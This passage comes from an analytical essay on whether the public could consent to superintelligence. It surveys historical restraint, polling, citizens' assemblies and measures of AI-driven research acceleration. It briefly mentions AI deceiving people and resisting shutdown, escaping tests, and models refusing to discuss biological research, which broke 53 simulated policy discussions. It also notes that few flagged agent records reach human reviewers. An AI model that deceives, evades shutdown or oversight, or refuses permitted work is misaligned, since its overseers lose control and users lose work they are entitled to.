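| Recombinant DNA, 1974–77 | Low for most research, high for weapons | Low | Hard without inspecting laboratories | Scientists at Asilomar, then a residents' board and city council in Cambridge | Partial pause, then permission with conditions |
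| Zwentendorf, 1978 | None as a power station | High | Very easy | Austrian voters | Never switched on |
| Heritable genome editing | Low | Low | Hard before a birth or announcement | Mostly scientists and ethicists | Mostly held back, with a breach in 2018 |
| SCoPEx, 2021 | Low | Low | Easy | An advisory committee, and the Saami Council after it objected | Cancelled |
| Mirror bacteria | Uncertain | Years of specialised research | Hard | Mostly scientists | Call to hold back before anyone could make one |

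Among the six cases, the project with the highest military value went ahead with the least consent. Cost and ease of detection explain less of the difference, since people held back both the Zwentendorf nuclear plant, which was expensive and impossible to hide, and heritable genome editing, which is cheap and easy to hide. Six cases are far too few to establish a rule, and the most secret projects would be missing from any such list.

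### Maas's list of abandoned technologies

Matthijs Maas, who studies law and AI governance, has assembled a much longer list of about 160 candidate cases in which people delayed, limited or abandoned a technology. Maas says that many of them need further study. *Paths Untaken* (2022), on Verfassungsblog, describes a selection.

The weapons on the list include a bomb that Teller planned but nobody built. Its yield would have been 10 billion tonnes of TNT, about 670,000 times that of the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. The list also includes radiological "death dust", which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up on. Of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states started or considered, most ended without a bomb.

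Maas finds many reasons for holding back. Sometimes governments feared the risks or wanted to keep a treaty. Other projects ended because officials fought among themselves or money had gone elsewhere. A few delays came from mistakes. In England, for example, investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly thought Parliament had banned them.

Maas argues that people underestimate how common restraint is because they remember the weapons that governments built better than the ones they didn't. In hindsight, people also tend to assume that a government dropped a project because it would never have worked.

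That assumption is sometimes correct, which weakens the list, because giving up something of little use is not the kind of restraint that matters for AI. The United States abandoned nuclear-powered aircraft partly because they were expensive and missiles could do much of the same job. A 10-gigatonne bomb would have been of little use to anyone with plenty of smaller ones.

Other entries on Maas's list of abandoned technologies were delays that later ended. India's nuclear programme suffered from infighting, but India tested a bomb in 1974. The Soviet Union got its intercontinental missile in 1957. In the early 1990s the US military's research agency ended a ten-year programme to build "machines that think", but this did not prevent AI. The list also includes Project Westford, a plan to put half a billion copper needles into orbit to reflect radio signals, but the United States put needles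 into orbit in 1963 before dropping the idea.

The causes are also open to dispute. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to drivers seeing petrol cars as more masculine, but batteries that ran down quickly explain it at least as well.

The largest difficulty is that Maas searched for cases of restraint. Without a count of the technologies that people pursued despite the danger, the list of 160 cases can't show how often restraint succeeds. The true number of cases is also uncertain, because counting the forgotten projects that Maas mentions would raise it, removing the useless ones would lower it, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

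States do not always build every powerful weapon they can. South Africa built six nuclear bombs and then dismantled them. Sweden and Switzerland had the skills to build their own but gave up their programmes. Many countries could go without nuclear weapons because the United States protected them, which suggests that a country is more likely to give up a weapon if it can get security in another way.

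### What AI has in common with these cases

AI most resembles the atomic bomb in its military value. Governments expect the best AI to decide who is strongest, and no country that believed this about a weapon has waited for permission from its own citizens or the rest of the world. Training a leading model is also extremely expensive, so only a few companies and countries can attempt it at present. That should make restraint easier to organise than it was for recombinant DNA, which any good biology laboratory could use.

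In other ways AI is harder to restrain than the bomb was. Maas names three conditions that seem to have helped restrain earlier technologies: a long, uncertain development path with nothing to sell along the way, control by a single institution, and public dislike. Maas judged all three to be weak or absent for AI in 2022. The first two are certainly absent now, because every improved model brings in money and several companies are competing to make the next one. The Manhattan Project had no customers, and a government could have cancelled it with one order.

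Large data centres are nearly as visible as the Zwentendorf nuclear plant, but research into better algorithms is much harder to detect, more like He Jiankui's gene editing, which the world learned about only after the twins were born.

AI also changes faster than the technologies whose developers waited successfully. The Cambridge board spent months on a technique whose basic dangers changed little while it deliberated. A board that took seven months over a frontier model might find that the developer had already trained its successor, unless the developer had to stop during the review. The Cambridge moratorium paused the riskier experiments, and the board's decision would have meant much less without it.

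Restraint has worked best when it covered a narrow activity and left people a useful alternative. Cambridge banned only the most dangerous recombinant DNA research. Bans on heritable gene editing still let doctors edit genes in ways that don't affect future generations. A ban on recursive self-improvement or superintelligence would resemble these rules more than a ban on all AI would, because companies could keep selling what they already have. But a developer that obeyed would give up what might be its biggest advantage over rivals, whereas Harvard lost little by leaving the most dangerous experiments to others.

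### "No technology ever waited for permission"

Developers of other technologies have had to wait for public permission. Harvard and MIT suspended the recombinant DNA experiments covered by the Cambridge moratorium until the city allowed them. Austria's Zwentendorf nuclear plant stood finished but idle until a national vote, and it never opened because voters rejected it. Drug companies wait for regulators to approve new medicines every year.

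A narrower and much more plausible version of the claim is that no technology that promised decisive military power has ever been held back until the public gave permission. These cases don't refute it. The states that gave up nuclear weapons programmes did so mostly by government decision, often in secret. Anyone who wants the public to authorise superintelligence is asking for something new and should say so.

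A lack of precedent is evidence of how difficult restraint will be, but it has little bearing on what developers owe the people they endanger. Doctors long experimented on patients without telling them. That history was a poor reason to continue the practice, and medicine now requires consent.

Asking the public also doesn't guarantee restraint. In 1962 Swiss voters rejected a proposal to ban nuclear weapons by about two to one. A year later they rejected another that would have required a referendum before the army could acquire them. The Swiss government chose restraint anyway, signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and ending its last nuclear weapons planning in 1988.

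## What the public wants and how it could decide

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, and in several 2026 surveys large majorities favoured stricter rules. It is harder to tell whether they would refuse superintelligence if asked, because most pollsters ask about AI in general and seldom make people choose between two things they want.

### What Americans tell pollsters

The Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 American adults from September 24 to 28, 2026. In the poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast in the United States, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. According to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans chose "too fast". The poll had a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. NORC recruits its panel by random selection, which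 usually gives a better sample than letting volunteers sign up.

Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about eight in ten also thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Only about half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said so of competing with China, which is President Trump's main reason for refusing to slow down.

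Other news organisations got similar but not identical answers that autumn. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported that half of voters thought AI was moving too fast. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on September 18, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Yet in a Wall Street Journal poll that Austin cites, 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction to put safeguards in place.

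These last two results conflict less than they seem to. A pause to set up safeguards is temporary, so a person could want one without wanting AI to stop for good. The Journal's question also combined two things, so someone who cared mostly about a data centre going up nearby could have said yes without any view on frontier models.

Few pollsters have asked about superintelligence itself. In late September 2026, the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered voters about it, defining it as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. Mousicos (2026) reports in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that 58% opposed companies building it and 61% thought people would keep little or no control over it.

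The same firm had surveyed 2,000 adults a year earlier for the Future of Life Institute, which published its Statement on Superintelligence the same month. According to the institute's report, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 64% thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% wanted it developed "as quickly as possible", which the institute calls support for the status quo.

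Comparing 64% with 5% exaggerates the gap, because the first figure combines two answers and the second covers only the most enthusiastic one. The polling firm's full report, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), counts 16% as "bought in" to developing superhuman AI under current conditions and another 16% as ambiguous, so opponents still outnumber supporters four to one. But only 30% of the sample said "never", so roughly half of the opponents would accept superhuman AI once someone had shown it was safe.

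The respondents had first read a short description of superhuman AI. It mentioned "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks", and said that many researchers expect AI to go from expert-level to superhuman within months or even weeks. This fairly summarizes what some researchers think, but it may have alarmed people who had never heard it. The institute campaigns for a prohibition, so its wording deserves more scrutiny than a news agency's. The 2026 result suggests that the wording didn't create the opposition, though the same firm ran that poll, using a different question. Because the questions differed, the fall from 64% to 58% doesn't show that opposition has weakened.

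In the 2025 survey, 67% of respondents also expected somebody to build superhuman AI. Many people evidently expect the race to produce something they don't want, or don't want yet.

Americans agree even more about oversight than about pace:

- Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that, of 1,690 adults in July, 89% wanted independent reviews of the most powerful systems before deployment and 80% wanted the federal government to be able to block a risky one.
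- The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that 86% of 1,007 likely voters, polled on June 10 and 11, wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems.
- An earlier poll by the same institute for the news site Transformer offered people a choice between approaches. 73% supported safety requirements together with approval from a government board before deployment, 7% preferred to leave developers unregulated and 20% were unsure, according to Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds*.

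The third result comes closest to showing support for public authorisation. But approval before deployment would come too late if the company had already used the model in-house to build the next one.

### China and elsewhere

People in China appear to be more optimistic. Xinhua's *Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?* (2026) cites a survey in which 69% of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, doesn't name the survey or say how many people took part. The figure is plausible, but it is weak evidence, especially in a country where people may hesitate to criticise something the government promotes.

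Reporting from Beijing supports the same conclusion. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) reports that many people in China find warnings of an AI catastrophe remote and distinctly Western, partly because they expect the state to shut down a rogue system and arrest those responsible. People with that confidence might feel quite differently about a system that no government could switch off, and they can think AI is worthwhile in general without supporting superintelligence.

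In a poll by the London consultancy Public First, more than 90% of respondents believed AI would transform the world, although fears persisted (Chen, 2026, *China's AI outpaces global rivals but trails in trust, survey shows*). People could expect such a change with either hope or dread. There is little good evidence about whether people outside the United States, who are about 96% of the world's population, would accept superintelligence.

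### What a poll leaves out

Frazier (2026) writes in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* that polls give "only broad indicators" of how people may judge different proposals. One reason is that people can support proposals that conflict. In the 2025 survey, 64% supported an immediate pause on advanced AI, and at least as many supported regulating AI "like software." At least 28% must therefore have supported both (64 + 64 − 100), although companies can release most software without anyone's permission. Some may have thought of the two as successive steps, and others had probably never considered the question before the survey.

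Polls also rarely include a real trade-off. Austin cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 86% of Americans backed independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and Gallup also found that Americans preferred to keep safety rules even if AI developed more slowly. But for the majority who think AI is moving too fast, slower development is a benefit. Pollsters could ask a harder question: would people accept the rules if a cure for Alzheimer's disease came five years later, or if China took the lead? Many might still say yes, but we can't infer that from the 86% figure.

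A poll answer also isn't consent to a particular project. A person who tells an interviewer that superintelligence sounds fine hasn't learned who would build it, what precautions they would take or what would happen if they failed, and saying no wouldn't stop the project. The same limitation applies to answers that opponents of the race like. The 64% is good evidence that developers lack the public's permission, but it isn't a mandate for one particular ban.

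In a Bryson Gillette survey, respondents who knew more about AI were more likely to think possible extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI. The survey asked 16 questions about what AI can already do. Of those with at least 12 correct answers, 79% held this view, compared with 48% of those with seven or fewer. This seems to weaken the reply, sometimes made by defenders of the race, that the public knows too little about AI for its opinion to count, although 27% of Americans told Quinnipiac University (2026) in March 2026 that they had never used AI tools.

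This answer to the objection is weaker than it looks because the quiz favours it. The correct answers included that AI can already deceive people and that it can act to avoid being shut down. People who believed those things scored higher and were also more likely to be worried. The pattern changed when the firm grouped people by how much they said they knew. Among those who claimed advanced or expert knowledge, 46% supported unrestricted development, as did 52% of people who worked in AI, who may know more and also have more to gain. Neither grouping shows what ordinary people would think after studying the subject. To find out, somebody would have to give them the chance to study it and then ask them.

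### Six levels of public power

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) offers a scale for judging how much power a public process has. It adapts the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars, where control passes step by step from the driver to the machine. On this scale, control passes from a "unilateral authority", such as a company, to a democratic process. The right-hand column applies each level to superintelligence.

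| Level | What the public process does | A decision about superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | The company decides alone |
| L1 | Informs the authority, which chooses the subject and interprets the answer | The company asks people's views and then decides |
| L2 | Produces a full decision, which stands unless the authority changes or vetoes it by rules set in advance | A public "no" holds unless the board overrides it by a published procedure |
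| L3 | Makes a binding decision | The company cannot override a "no" |
| L4 | Starts automatically when a stated condition arises, and binds | Any project of a defined kind triggers a vote |
| L5 | Also decides when and how to hold such processes | Public bodies choose which projects need a vote and who runs it |

Consent requires at least L3, because at lower levels the company can still go ahead after a refusal. L4 would be safer, because at L3 a company could avoid a refusal by never holding the vote.

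A higher level isn't always better. Ovadya and colleagues warn that a binding decision from a badly run process can do harm, so they also ask whether the participants represent the population, whether they have good information and time to think, whether the authority can legally bind itself to the result, and whether outsiders are monitoring the process. They don't say which decisions should be democratic, but they think the moral case is strongest when a decision affects outsiders who can't reasonably opt out and the effects are large enough to justify the effort and expense of asking the public. Few decisions, if any, fit this description better than building superintelligence.

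### Elections and referendums

Elections are the most familiar way for a public to decide, and their results are binding. Every eligible voter can take part, but they vote for candidates, who also have positions on taxes, abortion and other issues. Voters also need candidates who disagree about AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Matt Levendusky of the Annenberg Public Policy Center, which studies American public opinion, says that people in both parties are worried about AI and are watching how politicians respond. Under those conditions, it would be hard to tell from an election whether voters want superintelligence.

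Legislatures deal better with several of the objections. They can hire experts, compel companies to hand over documents and hear trade secrets in closed session. They can also make the results of another process binding, which an assembly or opinion poll cannot do for itself. A law requiring Congress's approval before anyone began a defined kind of project would be L4. The decision to train a model in the United States is now at L0, or L1 when a company consults people.

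Speed and lobbying are the main difficulties. Congress has passed no law on frontier models, while three states have, and voters seem to like having states able to act when Congress doesn't. The AI Policy Institute found that 70% wanted states to keep some authority over AI, at least until Congress acts, and 16% would bar them from regulating it. Voters are suspicious of lobbying. In Verasight's poll, 43% thought rules drafted by the industry were mainly for the companies' benefit, and 9% thought they mainly protected the public.

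A referendum avoids the bundling problem by putting one question to everybody. It can also stop a finished project, as Austrian voters did with their nuclear power station. But most voters have little reason to study the question, since one vote hardly ever changes the result. Whoever writes the question can also word it to favor one side. Oregon has tried a partial remedy. In several elections starting in 2010, small panels of randomly chosen voters studied a ballot measure for a few days and wrote a page about it for the official voters' pamphlet.

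### Citizens' assemblies

The organisers of a citizens' assembly choose its members by lot so that the group resembles the population in age, sex, region and education. The members hear experts and advocates, discuss the question over several weekends and vote on recommendations. They don't have to campaign for a seat, so they have no donors to repay. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* reports that ten European Citizens' Panels have brought together about 2,000 people from across the European Union, and argues that random selection also protects the panels from capture.

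Most citizens' assemblies only advise. In France, President Macron promised in 2019 to pass on the proposals of a 150-member climate assembly "without filter", but then rejected some and watered down others. Ireland did better by combining an advisory assembly with a binding referendum. The assembly, made up of 99 citizens and a chair, recommended changing the constitutional ban on abortion. Parliament then put the repeal to a referendum, and about 66% of voters approved it in 2018.

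*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* separates four jobs an assembly could do in a decision about superintelligence. Ordinary people can judge what society values and how much risk it should bear, and can later judge whether an institution acted properly. They are badly placed to work out why a model has just escaped from a test, because that takes specialists, speed and sometimes dangerous information. For emergencies, the essay suggests that an assembly set limits in advance, so that officials can act quickly within them.

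This division also answers much of the objection about trade secrets. An assembly can decide whether a 5% chance of catastrophe is tolerable without seeing a company's code. Someone with access to the code still has to judge whether 5% is the right figure, and the members have to trust that person. They could hear from evaluators whom the company neither chose nor pays, and from others who disagree with those evaluators. The organiser's power is a bigger problem. A lottery keeps companies from picking the members, but whoever picks the speakers and writes the question can steer even a randomly chosen group.

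Assemblies are slow. If the developer keeps working in the meantime, an assembly that meets for six months may reach a decision about a system that no longer matters. This is less of a problem if the project has to wait for the assembly. DemocracyNext's *AI governance* treats the slowness as partly an advantage, "an intentional way to slow things down just enough" to reach legitimate and safe decisions.

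### An assembly for the whole world

A national assembly leaves out everyone abroad, so some people want a global one. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both the companies and national governments. Hélène Landemore, a Yale political theorist who helps design such assemblies, wrote the essay with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador. They argue that the race, both between companies and between countries, is an assurance game, in which each side would cooperate if it trusted the others to do the same. They think this trust requires both verification and a witness that every side finds credible, and that evaluators hired by the companies could not be that witness.

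If the 1,000 seats in such an assembly were allocated by population, about 170 members would come from China, nearly 180 from India and only about 40 from the United States, where most of the leading developers are. The American government seems very unlikely to accept the assembly's verdict. Chinese members might also worry about contradicting their government, even if promised anonymity. A global assembly would more likely begin at L1 and gain influence only if governments were embarrassed by ignoring its conclusions.

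Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, wrote that people were already setting up a permanent global assembly, with climate change as its first subject. One of the cheaper designs in Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) would have partners around the world hold local discussions on a common plan and combine the results in a global report. The Citizens' Track on AI campaign wants community assemblies like these to be central to international AI governance. Local discussions would reach people a single meeting could not, but they would leave even more power with whoever combined the results.

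### Consultations run by the companies

The developers have already consulted many people. The figures below come from *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* by Landemore, who advised OpenAI on its programme.

| Exercise | Who took part | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Democratic Inputs to AI, 2023 | 10 teams, from nearly 1,000 applicants | Ways to collect public views on the use of AI |
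| Anthropic, Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Principles for a model to follow |
| Anthropic, interviews by AI, 2025 | Nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries | How they use AI and what they hope from it |
| Meta, Community Forum, 2022 | Nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries | Bullying in virtual reality |
| Meta, Community Forums, 2023 and 2024 | More than 1,000 people each time | Chatbots' openness with users, cultural sensitivity and data retention |

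Ovadya and colleagues place both Collective Constitutional AI and Meta's forums on AI at L1. For Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic removed duplicates from the public's principles, reworded them slightly and used them to train a research model. It later used one of the principles to train a model it released. The exercise could have reached L2 if Anthropic had fixed in advance how it would accept or reject the public's proposals. A promise to adopt the result would have made it L3.

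Landemore reports that the model trained on the public's principles was less biased in some areas than the one trained on Anthropic's own. But in January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude that a small internal team had written with help from Claude and a few outside experts.

Meta does have one body with real power, its Oversight Board, which makes binding decisions about whether individual posts may stay up. Ovadya and colleagues rate those decisions L4 because they happen regularly and don't depend on the company choosing to ask for them. The board isn't democratically representative, and its broader policy advice rates only L1, but it shows that a company can choose to give up the final say.

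The table doesn't cover whether the company should build more powerful AI. The interviews also reached only people who already used Claude, so they left out people who avoid AI because they dislike where it is going. A random sample of 1,000 adults would be better for this purpose than these 81,000 users.

Landemore nevertheless wants to start with the companies, because nobody else can reach so many people quickly. ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026. In Landemore's plan, AI models would first question people around the world and, within months, draft a statement of what AI should and should never do. People would then correct the draft in online discussions. Finally, citizens' assemblies and referendums in every country would feed into a global assembly that could ratify or replace the statement.

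The statement would have no more legal force than the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments break daily but critics can still cite. Landemore also concedes that the models would distort what people say. The Economist compared 25 leading models with a values survey covering 88 countries and found that some were more secular or more individualist than any society on Earth. A company that stands to gain from one answer would run the process, so the plan depends heavily on its later stages, but by then the first draft might already have set the agenda.

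### When AI does the deliberating

Governments have also used AI to handle large consultations. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes how software sorted more than 100,000 responses into themes for the British government's AI Safety Summit in 2023. A newer idea is for AI agents to argue on people's behalf, rather than only summarise what people have written.

*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, compared three ways for people to help set AI policy. Each of 746 people used all three to help divide an AI safety budget between four priorities. In one, a single AI model interviewed the person and wrote the policy. In another, an agent interviewed the person and then represented them in a discussion with other agents. In the third, the person joined the discussion directly.

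Most people liked speaking for themselves best. On a scale where the single model scores 0 and direct discussion scores 100, the agents scored 68 for satisfaction and 82 for fairness. That is a good result for a method that could let someone join fifty discussions instead of one. But even in the direct discussion, the other four participants were AI agents playing invented people, so the experiment doesn't compare agents with a real citizens' assembly.

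Anthis and colleagues also ran 5,947 discussions without any humans to see what gives an agent influence. They measured how close the group's final budget came to what the agent's simulated person had wanted:

similarity = 100 − ½ × (sum of the four differences)

Suppose someone wants to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the group settles on 25 each. The differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15, so the similarity is 100 − 20, or 80.

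Agents did better when instructed to write at length, cooperate less or state exact numbers, and when they spoke later. Agents built on Anthropic's Claude had more influence than those built on any of the four other models, and Mistral's had the least. People who knew how to instruct an agent, or had access to a better one, would therefore count for more than others, unlike in a vote, where every person counts once. The models' makers could also affect what the agents discussed, since 53 further discussions failed when models refused to talk about biological research.

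Agents could consider information that a company or government can't share with the public, such as trade secrets, but the people they represent couldn't check whether the agents had understood it or argued well. That may be acceptable for a minor budget, but it is a poor way to obtain consent to superintelligence, because people would not know what their agents had agreed to, and the agents would come from the companies asking for permission. In the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, Liz Barry and Joseph Gubbels similarly object to simulations that replace citizens' voices with an algorithm's version of them. Anthis and colleagues recommend using agents to amplify human input rather than replace it.

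### What a ballot would have to ask

The "strong public buy-in" that the Statement on Superintelligence requires could come from a good advertising campaign. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, remembers hearing colleagues say things like "We need to sell the public on AGI", because otherwise people would be angry and not let the company build it, as Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* quotes. A ballot would be a better test if its question described an actual proposal, for example:

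> Under the attached conditions, should the law allow this developer to build an AI system intended to outperform people at nearly all intellectual work?

To answer this, voters would need to know some things that no pollster has yet told them:

- what the system would be able to do, including whether it would design its own successors;
- how likely the developer and independent experts think a catastrophe is, and how far they disagree;
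- which benefits people could not get from narrower AI, and who would receive them;
- who could stop the project after a yes vote, and up to what point;
- what would happen after a no vote, including what the government would do if another country went ahead.

The last item would be the hardest to write fairly. The claim "If we don't build it, China will" might be true, in which case voters would need to hear it, but it might also be a way to frighten them into agreement. An assembly chosen by lot could write the information page after hearing both sides, as in Oregon. That would give the developer less control over the page, and voters might trust it more than one from the government.

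Voters could refuse the project only if a no vote stopped it. The law would have to bind every developer in the country, including those who hadn't applied, and work on the system would have to stop during the campaign. Voters would also need to know that a no vote means "not now". Otherwise people who want to wait for better safety research, roughly a third of the 2025 sample, would have to choose between a project they think is too dangerous and a permanent ban they don't want.

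If the public votes no, a government can hold another vote later. Irish voters rejected two European treaties, in 2001 and 2008, and approved each of them about a year later after winning concessions. Approving superintelligence might be irreversible, because a system that escaped control couldn't be recalled. This difference is a good reason to require more than a bare majority for approval.

Even a well-run American vote with a large majority would include only about 4% of the world's people. It would settle whether American developers had their own country's permission. The other 96% could refuse only through their own governments, and only if those governments had leverage over the United States.

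## Whether self-improvement has a start at which permission could be asked

Voters can refuse a project only if they vote before it begins. Proposals to require permission for recursive self-improvement (RSI) therefore assume that it will have a beginning. But AI already does much of the work of building AI, and nobody can name the day when that started.

### From writing code to training a successor

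Anthropic writes that until 2023 its staff built models much as any technology company builds software. They then began copying short pieces of code from chatbots. Since 2025 they have given whole tasks to agents, which now work for hours and pass some of the work to other agents. The table extends this history to the point where people are no longer needed.

| What AI does | What people still do |
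|---|---|
| Suggests short pieces of code | Write most of the program and test it |
| Writes and runs code for hours | Set the goal and review the result |
| Designs and runs experiments | Choose the problem and define success |
| Chooses the research | Decide whether to train the next model |
| Trains its own successor | Nothing that the process depends on |

The leading developers have reached the third row for some tasks. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, which was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant doing no better than the weak supervisor, and 100% meant matching a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. But people had chosen the problem and written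 the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

Evidence about the fourth row is mixed. Anthropic asked its models what to do next at 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course. Its best model from November 2025 beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and its best from April 2026 did so 64% of the time. This was an easy test, because the researcher had chosen poorly in every case and another copy of Claude was the judge. Salvaggio describes a harder test, in which agents worked on the research questions of unpublished papers and human researchers graded the results. The agents could set up experiments but kept pursuing approaches that had plainly failed.

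Progress is uneven even within one company. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finish, without help, 46% of research tasks that last two to four hours, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks related to running models. A developer can therefore be in several rows of the table at once.

### What the companies count

In September 2026 Anthropic reported in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that AI led 26% of its research in August, up from less than 1% in February. ifeng's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude judge graded each kind on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. AI "leads"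 when it does most of the task from a general instruction while people supervise, which is one step below full autonomy. The judge found no fully autonomous work.

The 26% figure depends on a Claude model's judgement of other Claude models, so outsiders have reason to repeat the exercise. It is also weak evidence of how closely people supervise. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of agents' work each week, and about 50 of those reach a human reviewer.

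OpenAI counts time instead. By mid-August its researchers were running 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday (Jungco, 2026, *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*). *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that this measures how long agents run, in eight-hour units, not what they discover. An agent that spends all night on a hopeless idea adds at least one workday to the total. The count is still useful for showing how quickly habits are changing, since agent workdays per researcher rose elevenfold in five months of 2026 (Ginns, Preston and Murray, 2026, *How to govern self-improving AI*).

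OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, and that it aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. It cautioned that overall progress probably wouldn't keep up with OpenAI's measures of agents' activity, and said that people still set priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

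### Why the share of code is a poor measure

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase in May 2026, compared with a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. This is probably the most quoted figure about recursive self-improvement, but it is a poor guide to the speed of progress.

AI makes code easier to write, so people produce more code of little value. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, guessed in 2025 that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code. Anthropic's typical engineer now adds eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

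Coding is also only one part of research. A December 2026 essay on the Chinese technology site Huxiu makes this point with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If coding takes a fraction f of the time and AI makes it k times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

If coding takes 40% of a project's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole project goes about 1.6 times as fast. Even instant coding would raise that only to about 1.7, because people would still have to choose experiments and wait for chips to run them.

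AI can write most of a lab's code without working alone. At Google DeepMind, AI produced 91.3% of code changes as of September, according to the Huxiu essay, but only 11.9% of the changes submitted for merging were "fully autonomous", meaning they took fewer than three rounds of human instruction. For the other 88.1%, people set the direction, corrected the AI several times or rewrote core parts by hand. The essay concludes that AI is speeding up research with people involved, and that independent recursive self-improvement has not arrived.

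In an interview published on November 29, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement (RSI) a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) describes this RSI as AI helping scientists to design, train and debug its successors. By that definition, RSI can be under way while people still direct most of the work. A law against "starting RSI" would have applied to Google DeepMind under its chief's definition but not under Anthropic's, which requires full autonomy.

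### How much faster Anthropic is moving

The best outside evidence about speed comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data. METR took no payment, although Anthropic let it use its models for free, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

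METR estimated that AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmark scores, had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as over the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. The benchmarks mostly contain tasks with clear answers, so progress on vaguer work could be slower.

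METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. The researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Other causes are possible. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that progress across the industry accelerated by 90% in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. METR's comparison period starts in March 2024, so the 2024 jump can't explain the current acceleration, but another new training method might.

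Outsiders can't check this. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

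If AI really has doubled Anthropic's progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out roughly how much. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, alongside bigger training runs. If the runs keep growing at the old rate, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms in turn takes both labour, L, and computing power for experiments, C. If these matter equally, the rate of improvement is proportional to

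√(L × C)

With C unchanged, doubling the rate takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because the easiest discoveries are made first. The figure is very uncertain, but by the time anyone measures a doubling, researchers may have been working several times faster for months.

### What would count as starting

Jackson, in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, separates routine AI development from true RSI and asks which configurations call for stronger safeguards. Jackson directs AI security research at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit. The focus on configurations helps because the same model can be a routine tool when an engineer checks its work but not when it decides what to train next. Ginns and colleagues' definition fits this approach. They define RSI as an AI system proposing,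 making, evaluating and integrating changes to itself or its successor without human involvement. Like Anthropic's definition, theirs excludes a company where a person still approves each change.

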